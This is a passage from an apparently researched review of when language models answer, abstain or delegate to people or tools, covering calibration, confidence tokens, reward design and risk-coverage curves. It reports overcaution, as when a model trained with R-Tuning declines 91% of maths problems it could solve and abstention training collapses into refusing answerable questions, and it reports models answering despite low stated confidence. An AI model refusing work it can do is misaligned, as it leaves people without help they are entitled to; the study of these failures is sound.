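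In Phase 4, the prompt gave a threshold between 0% and 100%. The models had to answer if their confidence was above it and otherwise delegate by asking an all-knowing model for advice. All four models delegated more as the threshold rose, but none followed it exactly. A model with 80% confidence should start delegating when the threshold passes 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o already delegated half the time at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%.

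Gemma reached this result only after the researchers reworded the prompt. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it delegated fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most delegation at a threshold of 100%. A tester who tried only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma had a fixed habit of answering.

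### How accurate the signal is

A model that acts on its confidence will still keep many cases it gets wrong if its confidence is a poor predictor of its errors. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. The additional answers were therefore right about 51% of the time, only slightly less often than the answers Gemma gave when steered towards low confidence.

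The table below shows how often each model abstained in Phase 2 and its implicit threshold, which is the confidence at which it abstained half the time. The last two columns are rough estimates from the numbers of right and wrong answers in Phases 1 and 2. They are based on the assumption that a model's answers stayed the same unless it abstained, although GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18% of questions.

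| | Abstained | Implicit threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 31% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 74% | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% | 68% | 53% | 39% |

Each model withheld a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but the gap never exceeded 14 points. These rates give a d′ between about 0.2 and 0.35, compared with 0.92 for model A.

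The models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.63 for Gemma and between 0.68 and 0.75 for the others, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 to 0.9 if the two curves have equal spread. Withholding the answers with the lowest token probabilities would have been at least twice as sensitive as each model's own choices. These models seem to have a weak signal of which answers are wrong and to use only part of it.

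A model's activations may not predict whether its answer will be right any better than its token probabilities do. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from Gemma's activations just before it answered. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.59, no better than that of the token probabilities. The same activations helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities and stated confidence, so something else that they have not identified also influences Gemma's choice.

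### Doubt that does not change the answer

Models have a clearer signal when a question has no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that included open problems, reading passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Before a model wrote anything, the study compared the model's highest scores for two kinds of token: those that begin an answer and those that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

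The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models detect that a question is unanswerable but fail to act on it.

The 27% alone does not establish this, because the models also declined 32% of the answerable questions. With an AUROC of about 0.8, even a cutoff that made the two error rates equal would leave both a little under 30%. On average, then, these models had neither a strong habit of answering nor a threshold that was clearly too low.

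A second experiment gives better evidence that models have a signal they don't use. Nguyen and colleagues identified the small parts of each network that most affect the choice, typically about 5% of the total, and trained a classifier on their outputs. The classifier raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. Moving a threshold cannot raise the AUROC, so the networks must contain information that is missing from their final scores. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, which the models did not have when they chose. On two benchmarks not used in its training, the gain in accuracy shrank from 12.2 points to 6.9.

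The parts of a model that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the choice. Amplifying the abstaining parts by a factor of up to three worked much like raising the threshold for answering, because the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (20% instead of 30%) but also declined more answerable ones (42% instead of 32%).

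A model might reliably recognise when a loan file is missing a page but have little idea which complete files it will misjudge. Nguyen and colleagues did not study that kind of misjudgement.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the habit of answering to how developers grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The differing dates were a sign of low confidence, but the model answered anyway.

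Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

An abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model with no idea of the answer to a four-option question can expect 0.25 points from guessing.

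Such a test would penalise model B for delegating. B scores 80% if it decides all 1,000 applications, but 67% if it delegates its usual 250, because it loses credit for the 130 it would have decided correctly and gets none for avoiding errors on the other 120.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, HLE and the programming test SWE-bench, grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains invented facts.

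They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). RiskEval, the test by Wang and colleagues, uses the same scoring rule, but its prompt gives the penalty without the threshold.

The calculation is sound, but it describes how to maximise a test score. A score can change a model only if developers train models with similar rewards or use scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues support their argument with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment that trains models under different grading rules.

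The habit could also come from human feedback. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about grading but adds that the people who compare answers for RLHF often prefer confident ones. A model trained on their choices learns this preference, and new scoring rules for benchmarks would not remove it.

A shared incentive also doesn't explain why models differ so much. In Phase 2 of Kumaran and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 declined 82% of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4%. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, some models were too reluctant to delegate, while Grok 3 was too willing. However, developers may give benchmark scores different weight.

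Kalai and colleagues want developers to optimise models for tests that penalise wrong answers. In RiskEval, finished models were only told about the penalty in the prompt, which is a much weaker intervention. They hardly abstained more when the penalty was large, but this is only weak evidence against the proposed remedy.

### What post-training changes

Pretraining should make a model roughly calibrated. If a model overestimates the probability of texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should keep adjusting them until no such change helps. Post-training optimizes for other goals and can undo this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining alone and less so after reinforcement learning.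 The plots cover only one old model, but the more recent reviews described above reach the same conclusion.

The token probabilities of newer post-trained models are also poorly calibrated, but much of the error is easy to correct. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, the four models had expected calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.39. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on other questions, reduced the errors to between 0.03 and 0.11. The constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, which would turn a probability of 99% into about 75% if there were only two options.

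Temperature scaling does not change how a model's confidence ranks two-option questions, and the researchers treat AUROC as unaffected in general. Overconfidence that temperature scaling can correct therefore makes a fixed threshold too lenient, but confidence can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. The study did not include pretrained-only versions of the models, so it cannot show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

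*AbstentionBench* measured how post-training affects abstention. It contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a user gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A small language model classifies each response as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

The researchers compared pretrained-only Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3, a set of models saved after successive stages of post-training. Training on sample answers and then on people's preferences raised abstention on most types of unanswerable question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, lowered it. The drop supports Kalai and colleagues, because this stage most resembles right-or-wrong grading. However, abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped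 sharply during training on sample answers. The researchers suspect the samples included too few questions of this type.

They also found that fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. This average covers only two pairs of models: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B against Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B against Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects for which developers train reasoning models. When the researchers removed information needed to solve a problem, the models often invented it. Letting s1.1 reason longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

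The reasoning models expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, which is another sign that they had information about their uncertainty that they didn't use. Counting these expressions of doubt as abstentions would not solve the problem, because the models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer.

Later work does not support a general rule that reasoning makes models worse at deciding when to abstain or delegate. Reasoning improved these decisions in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments with stated costs, but it did not improve DeepSeek-V3.2's decisions in RiskEval.

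The reward used in training may matter more than the reasoning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives credit for "I don't know". With a moderate reward for that answer, models, particularly larger ones, gave fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

Instructions can also weaken a model's habit of answering. A prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention on *AbstentionBench* for both ordinary and reasoning models. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should have abstained, but it also made them decline 10% of the answerable questions. Since an instruction can change the behaviour this much, the model probably has a usable signal of when to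 abstain and a threshold for acting on it that depends on the prompt.

### Which fault in which model

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model failing to act on its own confidence. In RiskEval, it answered questions even when its stated confidence was too low to justify answering. On HLE, a rule that used this confidence to decide when to abstain did much better than the model's own decisions. A generally low threshold for answering can't be the reason, because the model delegated readily in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments.

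Llama 4 Maverick also has a weak signal. It was so confident in its wrong HLE answers that it still scored below zero under the same rule.

For GPT-5-mini, the evidence points more towards a low threshold. It had the lowest implicit threshold in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, and its behaviour changed when a prompt stated how serious an error would be or rewarded abstaining. But it did not respond to the penalties in RiskEval, so this threshold is not easy to move in every setting.

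Gemma 3 27B combines a weak signal with a low threshold. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B have higher thresholds, and their main problem in Phase 2 was withholding nearly as large a share of their right answers as of their wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B delegated most cases even at the highest accuracies, so they have no general habit of answering.

A habit limited to exam questions would fit the results better, because it could explain why GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick were cautious in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tasks but not on HLE, one of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues list as graded right or wrong. The comparison is only weak evidence, since the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

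A developer could test this by giving exam questions and loan applications to one model before and after training it with right-or-wrong rewards. Tülu 3 includes versions from both stages, but *AbstentionBench* tested whether they abstained on unanswerable questions, not on questions they would get wrong.

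## What changes when uncertainty is made explicit to the model

If a model uses only part of the information it has about its errors, it may help to put that information into a form the model or a rule can act on. The form can be a sentence in the model's reasoning, a special token after its answer or a stated percentage. Making uncertainty explicit can lead the model to delegate more cases or to delegate the right ones.

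A higher error capture rate alone does not show which of the two has happened. Suppose a new prompt makes model B delegate another 150 of the 750 applications it used to keep, and B picks them at random. About 16 of them will be errors, so B's capture rate rises from 60% to 68% (136 of its 200 errors). But B also delegates 264 of the 800 applications it would get right, or 33% instead of 16%. Its d′ falls from 1.24 to about 0.91, and if an error costs as much as four reviews, the lender's total cost rises from the price of 570 reviews to that of 656.

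### A sentence of confidence or doubt

*Nudgeability* (Rohit Saxena and Utkarsh Upadhyay, September 2026) tests how models respond when an expression of doubt appears in their reasoning. The models delegate to a software tool rather than a person. The main experiment covers nine open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM-Z1 families, with 1,000 problems from each of two question sets. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions require several facts, and the tool is a web search. MuSiQue's two-step questions come with the relevant passages in the prompt, and the tool picks out the most useful one.

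The experiment has four steps:

1. The model solves each problem without a tool, which shows whether it can succeed alone.
2. It works on the problem again with the tool on offer. The researchers record its reasoning and whether it answers or calls the tool.
3. They cut this reasoning just before the point where the model ended it, and add either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer".
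4. The model continues from there and either answers or calls the tool. The tool never runs, because only the choice matters.

Both versions are identical up to the added sentence of doubt. In one example, a Qwen3 model had to say whether Gandhi watched the television series *Bonanza*. Its reasoning had already established that he died in 1948 and that the series began in 1959, but after the sentence of doubt, it called web search to confirm the dates.

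Saxena and Upadhyay define sensitivity, S, as the delegation rate after the sentence of doubt minus the rate after the sentence of confidence. WT is the share of changes from the step 2 decisions that are well targeted, meaning that the model ends up delegating a problem it failed alone or answering one it solved alone. It counts changes in both directions after either sentence, so a problem can count twice.

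A WT of 50% is not what chance would produce. Suppose the sentence of doubt makes model B delegate 150 of the 750 files it kept, and the sentence of confidence makes it take back 50 of the 250 it delegated. If B chose at random, about 16 of the 150 would be errors and about 26 of the 50 would be files it gets right. Chance would therefore make 42 of the 200 changes well targeted, or 21%. The general formula uses four pools of problems, one for each combination of sentence and original decision:

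WT_rand = Σ(F × K/N) / ΣF

N is the number of problems in a pool, K is the number for which a change would be right, and F is the number that changed. The lift, L, is WT minus WT_rand.

In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the model delegated more after doubt than after confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, shifted by 53 to 70 points in a smaller test. But among the nine main models, a median of only 42% of changed decisions were well targeted, and the median improvement over random selection was 2 points. The table shows how much individual results varied.

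| Model and questions | Delegated after confidence | Delegated after doubt | Well targeted | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 8.5% | 22.3% | 58.2% | +18.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, StrategyQA | 26.6% | 43.9% | 44.1% | +11.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 57.0% | 95.9% | 54.7% | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 13.4% | 79.9% | 29.1% | −0.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, MuSiQue | 4.5% | 28.7% | 36.9% | −7.9 |

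Qwen3-32B has a higher share of well-targeted changes than Gemma 4 31B, but chance would produce almost all of that share. Across the 18 combinations, the lift over chance was clearly above zero in five and clearly below zero in one. In the other twelve, the model's selection was not clearly different from a random one.

Models that respond strongly get a low lift partly because of how lift is measured. Gemma 4 E4B changed 653 decisions on MuSiQue, nearly all of them from answering to delegating. It had been answering about 850 problems, roughly 250 of which it had failed when it worked alone. Even if its changes had included all 250, only about 38% of them would have been well targeted, some 9 points above chance. To score higher, the model would have had to keep answering more of the problems it could solve, despite the sentence of doubt.

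The sentence is also the same for every problem, so it contains no information about which ones the model will fail. That information has to come from the model, and these models had a little of it. With no sentence added, they called the tool more often on problems they failed than on problems they solved in 17 of the 18 combinations, by a median of 5.6 points. This gap equals the error capture rate minus the unnecessary delegation rate, and it is about 44 points for model B and 12.5 for model A. The experiment therefore shows that models follow an uninformative remark without checking it against the information they had. It doesn't show whether they would make good use of a remark that was usually true.

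Comparing the sentence of doubt with the sentence of confidence is more reliable than comparing either with no sentence, because even a neutral sentence can change how often a model delegates. Adding "This is the answer I arrived at" lowered Qwen3-32B's delegation on StrategyQA by 31.4 points, more than the sentence of confidence did. Cutting the reasoning and resuming it with nothing added changed delegation rates by a median of only 0.3 points. When Saxena and Upadhyay repeated the experiment with random sampling on three models, doubt always raised delegation, but the well-targeted share varied by 13 to 43 points between runs of the same combination. Those runs had only 100 problems each, so the targeting figure for any one model may be unreliable.

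### A free and perfect expert

A model might keep a problem because the tool seems unreliable or a good search query is hard to write. To remove these reasons, Saxena and Upadhyay replaced the tool with an expert that, according to the prompt, was free and always returned a correct worked answer. They added no sentence of confidence or doubt to the prompt. By the lender's cost rule, a free review puts the delegation threshold at 100%, so a model should delegate every problem on which its confidence is lower than that.

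The models still answered 64–96% of the MuSiQue problems themselves. On StrategyQA they answered 19–44%, except for Gemma 4 31B, which answered 79%. When working alone, they had failed 11–45% of the problems they kept. MuSiQue's passages were already in the prompt, which may have made help seem unnecessary.

Offering an expert instead of the ordinary tool did not make the models delegate more. The delegation rate fell by a median of 1.5 points and rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. But the models chose somewhat better which problems to delegate. With the expert, they delegated problems they failed more often than problems they solved in every combination, and the median gap grew from 5.4 to 10.2 points. As in Ackerman's game, the quality of the help does not explain why the models kept so many problems for themselves.

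A model still needs a good uncertainty signal when it can ask a human for help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which a model places pieces and can ask a human helper questions. The models asked more when the beliefs they reported were more uncertain. But when they placed a piece, a rule that flagged above-median uncertainty would have caught 57–68% of wrong placements and also flagged 41–48% of right ones. Making such a signal more visible to the model would mostly add unnecessary questions, so researchers have also tried to train a better one.

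### Training a model to attach a confidence token

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, use a model's own past mistakes as training data. Their method, Self-REF, has five steps:

1. The base model answers every training question, and the researchers check each answer.
2. They add a special "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one. They can leave out some of the wrong answers to adjust the mix.
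3. They fine-tune the model on these examples. It learns to give the right answers and to follow each answer with the appropriate token. The training ignores the text of the wrong answers, so that the model learns to flag them but not to write them more often.
4. On a new question, the model gives an answer, and the confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.
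5. If the score is below a threshold, a rule sends the question to a larger model.

The small model makes its uncertainty explicit, but the rule decides whether to delegate. The recipient is Llama3-70B, not a person.

Chuang and colleagues looked for the smallest share of questions they could send to Llama3-70B and still match its accuracy on the whole set. The table gives this share when Llama3-8B answers the rest. The comparison method also fine-tunes the small model, but measures its confidence by the token probabilities of its answer.

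| Questions | Answer's token probabilities | Self-REF |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90% | 39% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 70% | 49% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70% | 65% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 80% | 40% |

When the model simply stated its confidence, it had to delegate between 75% and 100% of questions to reach the same accuracy as with Self-REF. Self-REF required fewer delegations, whereas a method that only makes a model more cautious would lead to more. Better selection may not explain all of the improvement, because the share of questions delegated also depends on how accurate the small model is after fine-tuning and how often the large model succeeds where the small one fails. Measuring the error capture rate and the unnecessary delegation rate would separate these effects.

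The scores do not have to be calibrated for this to work. The rule ranks questions by score and sends the lowest, so it depends only on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, Mistral-7B trained with Self-REF had an expected calibration error of 0.369, the worst of the five methods, yet it needed to send only 70% of questions, compared with 95% or 100% for the others.

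Self-REF was less effective on questions unlike those in its training. After training on OpenbookQA, Llama3-8B had to delegate 70% of MMLU questions instead of 39%, while Mistral-7B's share rose from 70% to 75%. Chuang and colleagues call the loss from this transfer slight, which is fair for Mistral-7B but not for Llama3-8B.

The labels can also become outdated. They record what the base model got wrong, but the same fine-tuning changes the model's answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it grades the answers the model gives at each stage of training.

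### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward a model for both its answer and the confidence it states. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A right answer at 80% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer gets −0.64 at 80% confidence but −0.09 at 30%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

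Damani and colleagues took the pretrained-only version of Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally supplies two relevant paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. They removed one relevant paragraph in a third of the examples and both in another third, so that some questions warranted more confidence than others. They trained a second copy with a reward for right answers only. The table gives results on HotpotQA and, after the slash, averages over six question sets that neither copy had trained on.

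| | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

The copy trained with the ordinary reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. Together with its AUROC of 0.50, these figures are what we would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. A rule that delegated questions when the stated confidence was low would then delegate almost nothing. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy.

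RLCR improved discrimination less than calibration. Under the equal-spread assumption, its AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, below model A's 0.92. The token probabilities of the other copy's answers already had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so the information needed to rank answers was available without RLCR. On this task, which it was trained for, RLCR mainly gave the model a number that a lender could compare with a threshold. On the six new question sets, RLCR ranked answers better than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60. But its calibration error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA, so a threshold that worked on one kind of loan could be badly wrong on another.

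Training with the RLCR reward improved calibration more than telling the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained copy to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

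These experiments measure the confidence a model states, not whether it delegates. In RiskEval, models stated low confidence and answered anyway, so better confidence estimates may not lead to better decisions unless there is a rule for when to answer or delegate based on them.

### Rewarding abstention

The other approach is to reward the decision itself, as TruthRL does with +1, 0 and −1 for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, also tried −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. If an abstention earns a, a model with probability p of being right should answer when p − (1 − p) is greater than a, which means

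p > (1 + a)/2.

The three rewards therefore correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. Some of the shares and all of the kept accuracies are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
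| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that a positive reward causes excessive abstention, but this tradeoff is roughly what the higher threshold for answering requires. The increase should make the model give up answers that have a 50–75% chance of being right, and 63% of the answers it gave up were right.

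Whether that is excessive depends on how much worse an error is than a review. Suppose a reviewer who is always right handles the abstentions, and an error counts as much as four reviews. Per 100 questions, errors and reviews together would then be equivalent to about 102 reviews for the model trained with a reward of 0 and about 97 for the one trained with 0.5. The second model does slightly better, although it delegates more questions it would have answered correctly. If an error counted as much as only two reviews, the first would do better.

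Zhang and colleagues showed that some of TruthRL's gain in accuracy on the questions the model answers comes from better answers. But when questions are hard, training can also greatly reduce the number of right answers. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers on MuSiQue from 76.7% to 5.3%, but right answers also fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, and the model abstained on about 91% of the questions.

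Training a model to abstain on one task can also make it abstain on others where it could answer correctly. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 attempts. They trained the model on CRAG with each method, then tested it on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Before this training, the model solved 83% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%, apparently because it had learned a general reluctance to answer. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

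Reinforcement learning can produce the same failure. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that would lose points on average by answering everything. Training makes this model less likely to answer. If the same part of the model controls its tendency to answer all questions, it also becomes less likely to answer the ones it can solve. When the model answers with probability s, the size of each correction is proportional to s(1 − s). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that has almost stopped answering learns very slowly to start again.

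Developers commonly add a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, but in this analysis the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor. The average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the collapse looks like progress on a training chart. In the experiments, it took no more than ten training steps for models to stop answering questions they could still solve.

A common way of processing rewards, which TruthRL also uses, creates a further problem. It samples several responses to the same question, then divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer then scores −2.65 whether the original penalty was 1 or 4.5. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should learn to answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but when answers are this rare, it learns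 a threshold of 50%.

Collapse is not inevitable, since Che and colleagues proved it for simplified models, and ordinary language models do not meet all of the proofs' assumptions. Before TruthRL training, Qwen2.5-7B without retrieved documents got more CRAG questions wrong than right, but after training it still answered about a third of them. To prevent collapse, Che and colleagues propose making the model always answer and report a confidence, with a reward like RLCR's, and applying the threshold only once the model is in use.

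*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Four versions of reinforcement learning that rewarded the choice between answering and abstaining showed no consistent gains, though each used only 504 training questions. The study also left the original model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate whether a proposed answer to a question was right. After calibrating both, it compared the selector with a filter based on the original model's ratings of its own answers.

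On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9%. The error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, right answers rose from about 16 to 26 while wrong ones stayed at about 4.5, so the clearer signal let the system answer more questions without making more errors. The improvement did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, where the selector did better than the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers.

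In several of these methods, the developer also chooses how often the model abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning and controls the abstention rate with a fixed reward for stopping. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* also uses a reward for abstaining to directly control the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Adjusting this reward changes the model's willingness to answer but does not necessarily improve its sensitivity.

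Other work trains models to recognise questions that have no answer, rather than questions they would get wrong. *TIAR* (2026) adapts TruthRL's reward for this purpose, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a model for saying what information is missing.

### Human review before and after

The most direct evidence would come from letting a model choose which cases to send to a human reviewer, then measuring how often it delegates when its decision is right and when it is wrong, both before and after its uncertainty is made explicit. Two studies from 2026 come close, but in both, a rule rather than the model determines which cases are sent.

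*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) adds a verification layer to a system that classifies clinical texts. Without the layer, the system accepted all of its predictions, about 5,000, and 71.5% were right. The layer sent 27.7% of the cases to review, including 861 of the 1,425 errors and, by subtraction, 524 of the 3,575 right predictions. Its error capture rate was therefore 60.4% and its unnecessary delegation rate 14.7%. Kept accuracy rose to 84.4%. The d′ is about 1.3, slightly above model B's, so the layer did much more than raise the number of reviews. Because the baseline had no reviews, the comparison shows the value of the whole layer, not of making an existing signal explicit.

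*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) compares two versions of a system that sends some cases to people. One relies on the language model alone, and the other passes the model's output through a combination of uncertainty estimates. With Anthropic's Opus as the model, the combination raised the error capture rate from 68.5% to 86.6% and the delegation rate from 49.4% to 78.5%.

The extra reviews can account for the whole improvement, so there is no sign in these figures that the combination chose cases better. The first version decided 50.6% of cases itself, and those cases contained 31.5% of its errors. If it had sent more of them to review at random, until it decided only 21.5% of all cases, about 13.4% of its errors would have remained. Its capture rate would then have been 86.6%, the same as the combination's. This calculation assumes that both versions make the same errors,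 but the combination may have changed some predictions.

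## Sending the least confident cases to people

A lender can rank loan applications by the model's confidence in each decision and use a fixed rule to send the lowest-ranked ones to a loan officer, rather than letting the model choose which to delegate. Zhang and colleagues call this post-hoc selection. Unlike training a model to abstain, it doesn't change the model's answers.

### The risk-coverage curve

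Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, or 100% minus the delegation rate. Risk is the share of those cases it gets wrong, or 100% minus the kept accuracy. For N cases and a threshold τ, Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, defines them as

Cov(τ) = (cases with confidence of at least τ) / N

Risk(τ) = (wrong answers among those cases) / (cases with confidence of at least τ).

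Each threshold gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, and raising the threshold step by step traces the curve. Suppose the lender ranks 1,000 applications by the model's confidence and splits them into five groups of 200. The model makes 90 errors in the least confident group, then 50, 30, 20 and 10 in the next four groups as confidence rises.

| Coverage | Risk, ranked by confidence | Risk, random ranking | Risk, perfect ranking |
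|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 0% |

When risk is plotted against coverage, random ranking gives a flat line at 20%. A perfect ranking sends every wrong decision to the officer first, so its risk drops to 11.1% at 90% coverage and reaches zero at 80%. Ranking by the model's confidence gives a curve between the two.

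Model B's choices are a single point on this plot, at 75% coverage and 10.7% risk. At the same coverage, the rule in the example would have a risk of about 13%, so this lender would do better to let B choose. With a better confidence signal, the rule could have a lower risk than B.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the distance between a real curve and the perfect one the selective classification gap. In the example, the gap is 13.8 percentage points at 80% coverage. No model can close the gap entirely if some errors are unavoidable, for example because two applicants with identical files got different decisions.

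*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a model's error rate at different confidence cutoffs. The model got 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts wrong. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers with the highest top probability, and the most confident 35% contained no errors. Delegating the least confident 20% to people therefore covered about 64 of the 89 errors. A rule trained to predict which prompts to delegate did not do detectably better than ranking answers by top probability.

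### What rescaling changes

Rescaling confidence cannot change the curve if it preserves the ranking. Suppose a calibration map turns every 0.95 into 0.80 and every 0.90 into 0.70. The files that scored at least 0.95 before rescaling are exactly those that score at least 0.80 afterwards. The lender can therefore keep the same sets of files as before, with the same coverage and risk. Shen proves this for any strictly increasing map, and the AUROC is also unchanged.

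Calibration changes what the threshold means. A lender whose costs call for a 75% threshold can apply it directly to calibrated scores, but with raw scores it would first have to find the score that corresponds to a 75% chance of being right. At a calibrated threshold of 0.9, 90% is the minimum accuracy on the kept cases, because most of them have a higher chance of being right. Shen instead reads the threshold as meaning an accuracy near 90%.

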